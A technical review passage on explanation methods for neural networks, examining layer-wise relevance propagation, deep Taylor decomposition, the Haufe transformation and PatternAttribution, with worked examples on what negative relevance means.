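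A more damaging objection also applies to positive logits. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that repeated use of the z-plus rule gradually erases the information about which class the heatmap is supposed to explain.

For a given image, the rule passes relevance through each layer in fixed shares, which form a matrix with no negative entries. The heatmap is the product of these matrices, applied to the relevance at the top. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector. Changing the class can then change only the overall strength or sign of the heatmap, and people usually rescale heatmaps before viewing them.

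A small example shows why. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first always passes its relevance down in shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the second in shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Two classes start with all their relevance on different neurons:

| Layers passed | Class starting at neuron 1 | Class starting at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.720, 0.280 | 0.560, 0.440 |
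| 4 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.650, 0.350 |
| 8 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.666, 0.334 |

Each layer mixes the same two sets of shares with non-negative weights, so the results for the two classes move closer together. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passed down shares of 2 and −1 and the second 0.5 and 0.5, the difference between the classes would grow by half in every layer, and after eight layers the first neuron's relevance would differ by more than 25 between them. The relevances still distinguish the classes, but they become very large and cancel each other, which is also a problem.

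Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They first compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for the two animals were practically the same.

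They then replaced the relevance at the top with random vectors and propagated these down the network. With the z-plus rule, different random vectors led to relevance that pointed in almost the same direction in the lower layers. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeded 0.999999.

Sixt and colleagues also randomised the trained weights, starting from the last layer. The z-plus heatmaps kept their structure, although the whole map sometimes changed sign. The rule should produce this sign change when the new weights make the logit negative.

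Sixt and colleagues concluded that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence, but their results show that it isn't sufficient. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting (2, 1) produces negative values and still converged. The basic rule did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

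Using the basic rule in the top layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, much as Hägele and colleagues did, solved part of the problem. In VGG-16, the top layers could then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but couldn't change the fine detail within them. In ResNet-50, the heatmaps still converged across the whole image.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) gave a reason to expect similar heatmaps for different classes, which is that an image classifier detects all the important features regardless of class and only the output layer assigns them to classes. They preferred to test explanations on questions about images of geometric shapes, where the question determines which object matters. In the 2022 version of the study, they found that the z-plus rule highlighted the right object particularly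 well, and suggested that convergence might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

The result for the six-layer network is already evidence against that suggestion. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) repeated the experiment in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%, and compared 1,000 z-plus heatmaps. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but it did not visibly change when they changed the answer being explained, for instance from "cube" to "sphere". They attribute the shift to the architecture, which feeds the question into the network together with the image features, so a new question changes the activations. The heatmaps can therefore show correctly where the network found its information without explaining why it gave one answer instead of another.

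A second reply concerns the tests with randomised weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the similarity index used in these tests favours noisy heatmaps, because two unrelated noisy maps look very different. They also argued that a good heatmap should stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers, trained or random, can make it relevant, and strongly activated features tend to remain influential under random weights. In their test, they blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 images and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradient times input, although gradient times input does better in the randomisation tests.

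This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation, though Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check on whether the weights have any effect. The argument doesn't answer the rank-one result, because that result follows from the propagation rule itself, and the comparison between the correct class and a random one doesn't change the network's weights.

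More recently, researchers have tended to accept the insensitivity and study what the heatmaps show. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), heatmaps from modified propagation rules represent the input information that the network used, not scores of the inputs. This could justify positive heatmaps better than the original premise does, since a network either uses a piece of information or doesn't, and neither case requires a negative number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists failed sanity checks as a common consequence of modifying the propagation rules.

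### Whether the theory justifies its root points

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its gradient can change abruptly from one region to the next. A first-order Taylor expansion is therefore exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf also proved that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a root point is valid, so splitting the problem into smaller ones doesn't remove this restriction.

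They then distinguished two cases. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With a root point of zero that has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input, and negative values return. Montavon and colleagues had hoped to replace the gradient with something more stable.

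If the root points move with the input, the way they move affects the relevance that reaches the layers below. The theory places almost no restriction on this movement, and Sixt and Landgraf concluded that the theory can justify any explanation. The running example shows this freedom in a single neuron. Moving only the third input leads to the root (2, 1, 5). The relevances are then 0, 0 and 2, so the only input that inhibited the neuron receives all the relevance. This heatmap is positive and conservative, and it comes from a valid expansion of the neuron.

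Finally, they checked where the root points lie in practice. They built a network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and no positive biases, and computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs. Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input in only 38.70% of cases, though the theory requires 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the supposed root point was the same as at the original input. The basic, w-squared and z-plus rules also fell short of 100%.

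Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so even 38.70% may be too high. The result is enough to refute a general guarantee, but because the network was tiny and untrained, it doesn't establish how large the errors are in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger errors there, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

This criticism does not affect the derivation for a single neuron. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short companion to the main paper, starts from that case, where the neuron is linear for all inputs that activate it and a root on the boundary is unproblematic. The problem comes from treating the relevance of a deep neuron as its activation times a constant. That factor is constant only within one linear region, and many of the root points lie outside it.

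Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory. Others have tried to choose better root points. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the finding that roots can lie outside the linear region, and an earlier approach, PatternAttribution, learns root points from data. Members of the original group moved away from using z-plus in every layer as early as 2019, when a review by Montavon and others recommended combining the basic, epsilon and gamma rules, all of which can produce negative relevance.

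## The view that negative relevance can be the trace of cancelled noise

On both views so far, an input that receives relevance is informative about the class. Neuroimaging researchers had reason to doubt this before LRP existed. They often train a linear classifier on brain recordings, for example to tell from scalp electrodes which hand a person is imagining moving, and may then read its weights as a map of the brain process involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the best possible classifier can put large weights on electrodes that record nothing of that process. They warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue.

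Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a much stronger heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel's weight is therefore as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

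In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) used this observation to object to LRP. They argued that an explanation method should at least explain linear models correctly, because a linear model is the simplest neural network.

### Signal, distractor, filter and pattern

Kindermans and colleagues generate two inputs from two unknown quantities:

$$x = \underbrace{y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{s} + \underbrace{e\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}}_{d}$$

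Here $y$ is the value between −1 and 1 that the model should extract, and $e$ is a random disturbance unrelated to $y$. The signal $s$ is the part of the input that varies with $y$. The distractor $d$ contains no information about $y$ but is mixed with the signal. The pattern $a$, here (1, 0), is the direction in which the input changes when $y$ changes. The filter $w$ is the weight vector the model uses to extract $y$.

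Writing $a_d$ for the direction of the distractor, the model's output is

$$w^\top x = y\,(w^\top a) + e\,(w^\top a_d)$$

The filter must satisfy $w^\top a = 1$ and $w^\top a_d = 0$ for the output to equal $y$ whatever the value of $e$. The second condition makes the filter orthogonal to the distractor. In the example, the first condition sets the first weight to 1 and the second makes the two weights sum to zero, so the filter is (1, −1), which points 45 degrees away from the pattern.

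The same two conditions determine the filter for other patterns and distractors:

| Pattern | Distractor direction | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) |

Changing the distractor rotates the filter, while changing the pattern only rescales or reverses it, which is why Kindermans and colleagues say that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction. The filter and the pattern coincide only in the third row, where the distractor is orthogonal to the signal. In the last row, the first input has a negative weight even though both inputs rise with $y$. A negative weight can therefore fall on an input that is positively related to the target, or on an uninformative one, as in the first row.

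Cancelling noise does not always require a negative weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, where their averages are 1.5 and −1.5. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the second channel to the first removes some of it. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 without changing the distance between the classes. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the combination, even though the second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04.

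The argument applies only to noise that several inputs share. If each input has its own independent noise of equal strength, a model can only average the noise out, because no choice of weights can subtract it. Kindermans and colleagues note that, without a structured distractor, the smallest filter that extracts $y$ points along the signal.

### How the noise flips the signs

The model is linear and has no bias, so the basic rule gives each input its contribution as relevance. Holding $y$ fixed and changing only the noise shows how little the signs depend on $y$:

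| $y$ | $e$ | Input | Relevances | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 4, −3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | −2, 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | (2, 3) | 2, −3 | −1 |

Both relevances change sign between the second and third rows, although $y$ and the output are 1 in both. In the third row, the only informative input has negative relevance, and the input that measures only noise has positive relevance. The second and fourth rows have the same signs even though $y$ changes from 1 to −1. Whenever $e$ is greater than 1 or less than −1, both signs depend only on the noise.

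Kindermans and colleagues describe what happens by splitting the relevance into two parts:

$$w \odot x = w \odot s + w \odot d$$

For the input (4, 3), the signal contributes (1, 0) to the relevances and the distractor contributes (3, −3). The two distractor terms cancel in the output because the filter is orthogonal to the distractor, but they remain visible in a heatmap, which shows each relevance separately. The noise accounts for all of the second input's relevance of −3 and three quarters of the first input's relevance of 4. So if a blue pixel may be left over from cancelled noise, some red pixels may be too.

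The second input consists entirely of $e$, so its value alone gives no information about $y$. Calling it "evidence against" a high $y$ is therefore false as a statement about the data. The input is useful only in combination with the first, and researchers disagree about whether such an input should receive any relevance.

The −3 is correct as a description of the model's arithmetic. The model subtracts 3, and setting the second input to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. Bach and colleagues' reading requires only this. But the data could never produce the altered input (4, 0), because if the second input is zero, then $e$ is zero and the first input equals $y$, which can't exceed 1.

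### Why leaving out negative relevance does not help

Even if negative relevance can come from noise, a rule that produces none is not necessarily safer, as deep Taylor decomposition shows. A root point $\tilde{x}$ of the linear model satisfies $w^\top \tilde{x} = 0$, and so does the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a root point as an estimate of the distractor. Subtracting this estimate from the input gives an estimate of the signal, and multiplying that by the weights gives the relevances.

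| Rule | Relevances for (4, 3) | Relevances for (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4, −3 | −2, 3 |
| W-squared | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| True distractor as root point | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The basic rule uses zero as its root point and so assumes no distractor. The w-squared rule assumes that the signal lies along the filter, and always gives half the relevance to the uninformative input. The z-plus rule gives the right answer for the first input only because the distractor happens to make the second contribution negative. For the second input, it assigns all the relevance to the noise. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the z-plus rule only for non-negative inputs, so the second case is outside its intended use, but the derivation does not refer to the distractor at all. Only the last row recovers the signal's own contribution, and we must already know the distractor to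 calculate it.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues had already identified the basic rule's unstated assumption in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), and they tested its consequences on handwritten digits. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the images and computed heatmaps for a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The basic rule's heatmaps were crisp without noise and deteriorated as the noise grew, while maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable.

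The result fits their argument but is weak evidence for cancellation. They judged the maps by eye, and the paper describes no noise shared between pixels that a filter could have subtracted. The basic rule multiplies the gradient by the input, so noise in the pixels would have appeared in the heatmap even if the network cancelled nothing.

### From the filter back to the pattern

The weights alone can't reveal which inputs carry the signal, because a filter depends on both the signal and the noise. Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by combining the filter with data. Let $\hat{y} = w^\top x$ be the model's output, and subtract the averages from all variables. They then describe the inputs as a function of the output, which reverses the direction of the model:

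$$x = a\,\hat{y} + \varepsilon$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ must be uncorrelated with $\hat{y}$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat{y}$ and averaging over the dataset removes the remainder and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}[x, \hat{y}] = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})$. The pattern is therefore

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x, \hat{y}]}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a model with several outputs, whose filters form the columns of a matrix $W$, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{y}}^{-1}$. Neuroimaging researchers call this the Haufe transformation.

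In the two-input example, suppose that $y$ is 1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1, and that $e$ has a variance of 9. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 9\\ 9 & 9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the uninformative input correctly gets zero.

The sign of an entry in the pattern shows whether an input tends to be higher or lower when the output is higher. The sign of a weight shows whether the output rises or falls if we raise one input and hold the others fixed, so the two signs can differ. Relevance under the basic rule depends on the sign of the weight and on the input's value in one particular case, so it has no fixed relation to the sign of the pattern.

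This gives a way to distinguish the two explanations of the three-input neuron's −3 contribution. If the third input is typical of another class, it should tend to be lower when the neuron's total is higher, and its entry in the pattern should be negative. If it only measures a disturbance that the neuron subtracts, its entry should be close to zero. Keyl and colleagues' comparison with one-variable Cox models works similarly. A variable that the network used only to cancel noise should have had little effect in its Cox model, so the strong correlation they found suggests that such variables didn't dominate the network's explanations.

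Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and other noise 30%. They generated 100 such datasets and trained linear classifiers on each.

The filters had large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights recurred so reliably that they would have passed a significance test. The filter trained without regularisation had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Two kinds of regularisation, which penalise large weights, raised the average to 0.65 and 0.76, while the transformed patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

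The covariance of each channel with the class label, which requires no classifier, did about as well as the transformed patterns. Haufe and colleagues proved that the two are proportional for ordinary least-squares regression. In that case, a researcher could learn everything in the pattern by examining the inputs one at a time. The pattern shows where the signal is in the data but not how the model extracts it, so it can't replace the filter as an account of the model's computation.

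The pattern also depends on how well the model removes the noise. In the two-input example, a filter of (1, −0.9) produces the output $y + 0.1e$, which is nearly correct. But because the noise is strong, the covariances of the two inputs with this output are 1.9 and 0.9, so the uninformative input's entry is almost half as large as the informative one's. Changing the second weight slightly, to −1.1, makes the covariances 0.1 and −0.9, so the uninformative input's entry changes sign and becomes the largest in magnitude. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that noise left in the output makes noise-related channels appear in the pattern, and recommend checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

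### How researchers treat the sign of a pattern

The transformation has become a common step in neuroimaging, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the sign of the result. In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) interpret the sign directly. They scanned 59 people who watched distressing film clips and either reacted naturally, accepted their feelings or reinterpreted what they saw. They then trained classifiers to recognise each strategy and transformed the classifiers' weights into patterns. Compared with reacting naturally, acceptance was associated with higher activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, and reinterpretation with lower activity. The original weights and the patterns were very similar across most of the brain, so the transformation probably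 changed few of the study's conclusions.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, also kept the signs. They used the strength of connections between brain regions to predict people's self-reported ethnic or racial group and, separately, lifestyle factors such as income. To justify the transformation, they imagined one connection that equals the target minus noise and another that equals the noise. Adding the two, each with a weight of 1, predicts the target perfectly, but only the first is related to the target. Their later analysis depends on the signs because it compares the patterns for different targets. For instance, the patterns for group membership and income had a correlation of −0.70, which taking absolute values would have hidden.

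In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 28 people choosing between familiar and new options, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of choice apart. They used only the magnitude of the patterns, because class labels, regularisation and correlations between brain sources can all influence the signs.

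Swapping the labels of two classes reverses every sign, but a researcher who knows the coding can correct for that. Regularisation is a more serious concern because it can leave some of the noise in the output, as the filter (1, −0.9) does. The transformation was also not designed to separate correlated sources. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one also includes regions that belong to the other. By using only magnitudes, Yadav and colleagues avoid claims that their data may not support, but their maps can't show whether a region was more active during one kind of choice or the other. Leftover noise can also affect magnitudes, since the uninformative input in the example gets a sizeable entry with both imperfect filters.

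Machine learning researchers have applied the same distinction to the internal activity of neural networks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise which internal states of a language model lead to a correct answer. To steer the model towards such states, they used the average states of the two classes rather than the classifiers' weights, because the weights also cancel noise. For image networks, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction that encodes a concept, which corresponds to the pattern, from the direction that detects it, which corresponds to the filter.

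Both applications analyse one layer at a time with a linear classifier. LRP passes relevance through many layers, and every neuron in them has its own filter and possibly its own distractor. Kindermans and colleagues therefore had to estimate a separate pattern for each neuron.

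## PatternNet and PatternAttribution, and the negative values they leave

Kindermans and colleagues kept the layer-by-layer procedure of deep Taylor decomposition, but learned each neuron's root point, and with it the estimate of the distractor, from data. The two resulting methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, can still produce negative values. These values mean different things in the two methods, and they are not simply evidence against the class in either one.

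### How to judge an estimate of the signal

A signal estimator $S(x)$ takes a neuron's inputs and returns the part that counts as signal. The remainder, $\hat d = x - S(x)$, is the estimated distractor and serves as the root point. If $y = w^\top x$ is the neuron's total, the estimate must satisfy $w^\top S(x) = y$ and $w^\top \hat d = 0$. These conditions leave the signal almost entirely open, because

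$$S(x) = \frac{u}{w^\top u}\, y$$

satisfies both for any vector $u$ that is not orthogonal to the filter. Kindermans and colleagues therefore added a requirement: the estimated distractor should contain no information about $y$. They measured this with

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big)$$

The vector $v$ can weight the leftover inputs in any way, so the maximum measures how well a linear model could still predict $y$ from them. A $\rho$ of 1 means a linear model could not predict $y$ from them at all.

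In the two-input example from the linear argument, the inputs are $y + e$ and $e$, the filter is (1, −1), $y$ has variance 1, and $e$ has variance 9. If we assume the signal lies along the filter, the estimated signal is $(0.5y, -0.5y)$ and both leftovers equal $0.5y + e$. Their correlation with $y$ is 0.16, so $\rho$ is 0.84. With the true pattern (1, 0), both leftovers equal $e$ and $\rho$ is 1.

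The criterion detects signal left in the distractor, but not noise in the estimated signal. The basic rule treats the whole input as signal, so the distractor is zero and cannot correlate with $y$. Kindermans and colleagues left this estimator out of their comparison of $\rho$ values.

### The four estimators

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | Basic |
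| Filter | $\dfrac{w}{w^\top w}\,y$ | W-squared |
| Linear | $a\,y$ | Learned pattern |
| Two-component | $a_+\,y$ if $y > 0$, otherwise $a_-\,y$ | PatternAttribution |

The linear estimator $S(x) = a\,y$ follows from the criterion. The leftovers are uncorrelated with $y$ if $\mathrm{Cov}[x, y] = \mathrm{Cov}[S(x), y]$. Solving for $a$ gives $a = \mathrm{Cov}[x, y] / \sigma_y^2$, which is the Haufe transformation applied to a single neuron.

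In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues had already tried a similar rule. Using the pattern directly would make a layer's explanation the same for every input, so they restricted the pattern to active inputs and rescaled what remained. On noisy handwritten digits, noise affected the resulting heatmaps much less than it affected the basic rule's. The heatmaps also gave more relevance to the black areas beside a digit than to the digit itself.

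A ReLU neuron needs more than one pattern. Because it outputs zero whenever its total is negative, its weights only have to cancel the noise in inputs that activate it. If a neuron is inactive for every photograph taken at night, for example, its weights need not cancel disturbances that occur only at night, but a covariance over all photographs would include them. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated separate patterns for positive and negative totals. The pattern for positive totals is

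$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ averages over the inputs with a positive total and $\mathbb{E}$ over all inputs. The denominator ensures that $w^\top a_+ = 1$. The pattern $a_-$ has the same form, but explanations don't use it, since an inactive neuron passes nothing down.

### What the signs mean in each method

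PatternNet runs the gradient's backward pass with each weight $w_{ik}$ replaced by the pattern entry $a_{+,ik}$. This gives an estimate of the signal in the input, which Kindermans and colleagues displayed in the image's own colours. For a single neuron with a positive total, a negative value means that the input tends to be lower when the total is higher. The signal is a direction in the data, so its sign doesn't show whether the network adds or subtracts that input.

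PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the product of weight and pattern entry:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = w_{ik}\, a_{+,ik}\, R_k$$

The shares add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. Each share is the contribution of the estimated signal, and its sign depends on whether the weight and the pattern agree:

| Role of the input | Weight | Pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the total, and the neuron adds it | + | + | + |
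| Falls as the total rises, and the neuron subtracts it | − | − | + |
| Measures only noise | + or − | 0 | 0 |
| Rises with the total, but the neuron subtracts it | − | + | − |

An input typical of another class usually has a negative weight and a negative pattern entry, so its share of the relevance is positive. PatternAttribution therefore gives positive relevance to many inputs that count as evidence against the class under the basic rule.

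*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows this behaviour in an experiment where the sign of each contribution is known. A network was trained on artificial images of square and circular frames to decide which kind covered more area, and it was right more than 99% of the time. In one image, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. The circle lowers the score for "squares" compared with a blank image, yet PatternAttribution gave positive relevance to both kinds of frame. For a rejected class with a negative logit, it gave all the frames negative relevance.

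A linear version of the task reproduces both results. Let the score be the area of the squares minus the area of the circles, so the weights are (1, −1). If the two areas vary independently and equally strongly, the pattern is (0.5, −0.5) and each shape's share of the score is 0.5. PatternAttribution then divides a score of 90 into 45 and 45, and a score of −90 into −45 and −45. It in effect treats 225 pixels of each shape as distractor, because the total area doesn't determine which shape covers more. When the score is 90, the circle receives 45 because its area is below 225 pixels.

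This coherently explains the difference between the areas, but it can't show a reader which frames counted against the decision. In the examples Mamalakis and colleagues examined, PatternAttribution's correlation with the true contributions was about 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for gradient times input. Combining the basic rule in the dense layers with the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers gave 0.8 to 0.9. Their ground truth measures contributions relative to a blank image, which favours rules that use zero as their reference.

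### An informative input that scores negative

The last row of the table of signs can occur even when the pattern is exactly right. The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose two inputs both rise with $y$, with pattern (1, 0.5). Each also has noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two noises is 0.8. Among all filters with $w^\top a = 1$, the one that leaves the least noise in the output is

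$$w = \frac{\Sigma_n^{-1} a}{a^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} a} = (1.333,\, -0.667), \qquad \Sigma_n = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output noise has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the first input. The linear estimator recovers the pattern (1, 0.5) exactly, and the shares are

$$w \odot a = (1.333,\, -0.333)$$

If the output is 3, PatternNet returns (3, 1.5) and PatternAttribution returns (4, −1). The second input has negative relevance even though it rises with the target.

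The calculation uses only the estimated signal, so the −1 is not leftover noise. The model subtracts the second input because its noise resembles the noise in the first. This also subtracts some of the signal, and a larger weight on the first input makes up for the loss. The negative relevance correctly describes this arithmetic, but high values of the second input still go with high values of $y$ overall. They go with low values only if we hold the first input fixed, because a higher second input then suggests that noise has inflated both, and the best estimate of $y$ falls.

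The sign depends on the noise, even though the pattern stays the same:

| Noise correlation | Filter | PatternAttribution shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.857, 0.286 | 0.857, 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.333, −0.667 | 1.333, −0.333 |
| 0.95 | 1.75, −1.5 | 1.75, −0.75 |

The second input's relevance is negative when the noise correlation exceeds 0.5, which is the ratio of the two pattern entries. PatternAttribution therefore removes negative relevance from an input that measures only noise, but not from an informative input that the model also uses to cancel noise.

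### The experiments on VGG-16

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on VGG-16 with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. They learned the patterns from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. They fitted the vector $v$ on the other half and calculated $\rho$ on 50,000 validation images.

Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the leftovers and the neuron's total. The filter did somewhat better in the first layer, but was hardly better than random in the higher layers. The learned patterns removed much more. The linear and two-component estimators did about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the dense layers at the top, the linear estimator left a lot of correlation and the two-component estimator did best.

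Kindermans and colleagues concluded that distractors largely determine the network's weights. The result clearly shows that the network's filters are not patterns, but it is weaker evidence that the network cancels noise. A filter can differ from its pattern merely because some inputs are noisier than others. With pattern (1, 1) and independent noise of variance 1 and 4, the best filter is (0.8, 0.2), which gives more weight to the cleaner input and subtracts nothing.

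Their other test examined whole heatmaps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the relevance in each patch and replaced the patches with their average colour, starting with the highest sum. A good heatmap should make the probability of the predicted class fall quickly. The two-component estimator produced the fastest fall by a large margin. The identity estimator came next, slightly ahead of the filter, followed by the linear estimator, which beat only a random order.

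The linear estimator's poor result is surprising, because it was among the best in the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network. Its failure in the dense layers may have spoiled the heatmap, since all relevance passes through them first. Either way, a good $\rho$ for most neurons doesn't guarantee a good heatmap. The test is also weak evidence about negative relevance, because Kindermans and colleagues replaced only 100 of roughly 600 patches, beginning with the most positive, and positive and negative values within a patch could cancel.

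Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, applied a stricter procedure to brain recordings. Their networks used scalp recordings from 88 people looking at faces to recognise which of four emotions each face expressed. They removed the features with the highest relevance, retrained the networks and measured how much accuracy fell. Without retraining, a network may fail simply because it has never seen inputs with features removed. The results for PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP were mixed and depended on how many features the researchers removed. They recommended a simpler gradient method because it is the easiest to implement.

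Mayor-Torres and colleagues treated negative values from every method as irrelevant or as negative contributions, and never removed features that had them. This is a mistake for PatternNet, because a voltage that reliably drops when a person sees an angry face can be as informative as one that reliably rises. Their procedure would not have removed the voltage that drops.

### Why a pattern for each neuron may not be enough

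Kindermans and colleagues describe both methods as theoretically sound for linear models. The two-input example shows that this need not hold once the linear model has more than one layer. Suppose hidden neuron P adds the two inputs, hidden neuron Q copies the first input, and the output is $2Q - P$. This network computes exactly the same function as the single neuron with weights (1, −1). With linear patterns and an output of 1, PatternAttribution gives 2 to Q and −1 to P. Q passes its relevance to the first input, while P divides its own almost evenly:

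$$R_1 = 2 - 0.51 = 1.49, \qquad R_2 = 0 - 0.49 = -0.49$$

For the single neuron, the shares were 1 and 0. The input that measures only noise now has negative relevance again, because P's total consists mostly of noise. A hidden neuron's signal can be distractor for the output, and a pattern estimated for that neuron alone can't reflect this. PatternNet does no better, returning (1.51, 1.39) although the pattern of the whole network is (1, 0).

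This problem may partly explain why both methods performed well on linear data but less well in most nonlinear cases in the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark (2023).

Stacking the layers also weakens the connection to the class. Sixt and colleagues included both methods in their study of heatmaps that converge to a single direction. They pointed out that estimating a pattern means multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating this multiplication is a standard way to find the direction in which the data vary most, so even one step pulls the patterns of different neurons towards that direction. In their tests, PatternAttribution converged more slowly than the z-plus rule, but still exponentially, despite the negative shares it allows. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the example heatmap changed sign. They had no proof that PatternAttribution must converge, and their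 analysis used a single set of learned patterns.

Learning the root point from data has a clear advantage when the input coding changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers that made identical predictions, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The basic rule's heatmaps differed between the two networks, while PatternAttribution's were the same. Mamalakis and colleagues found the same stability with their frames.

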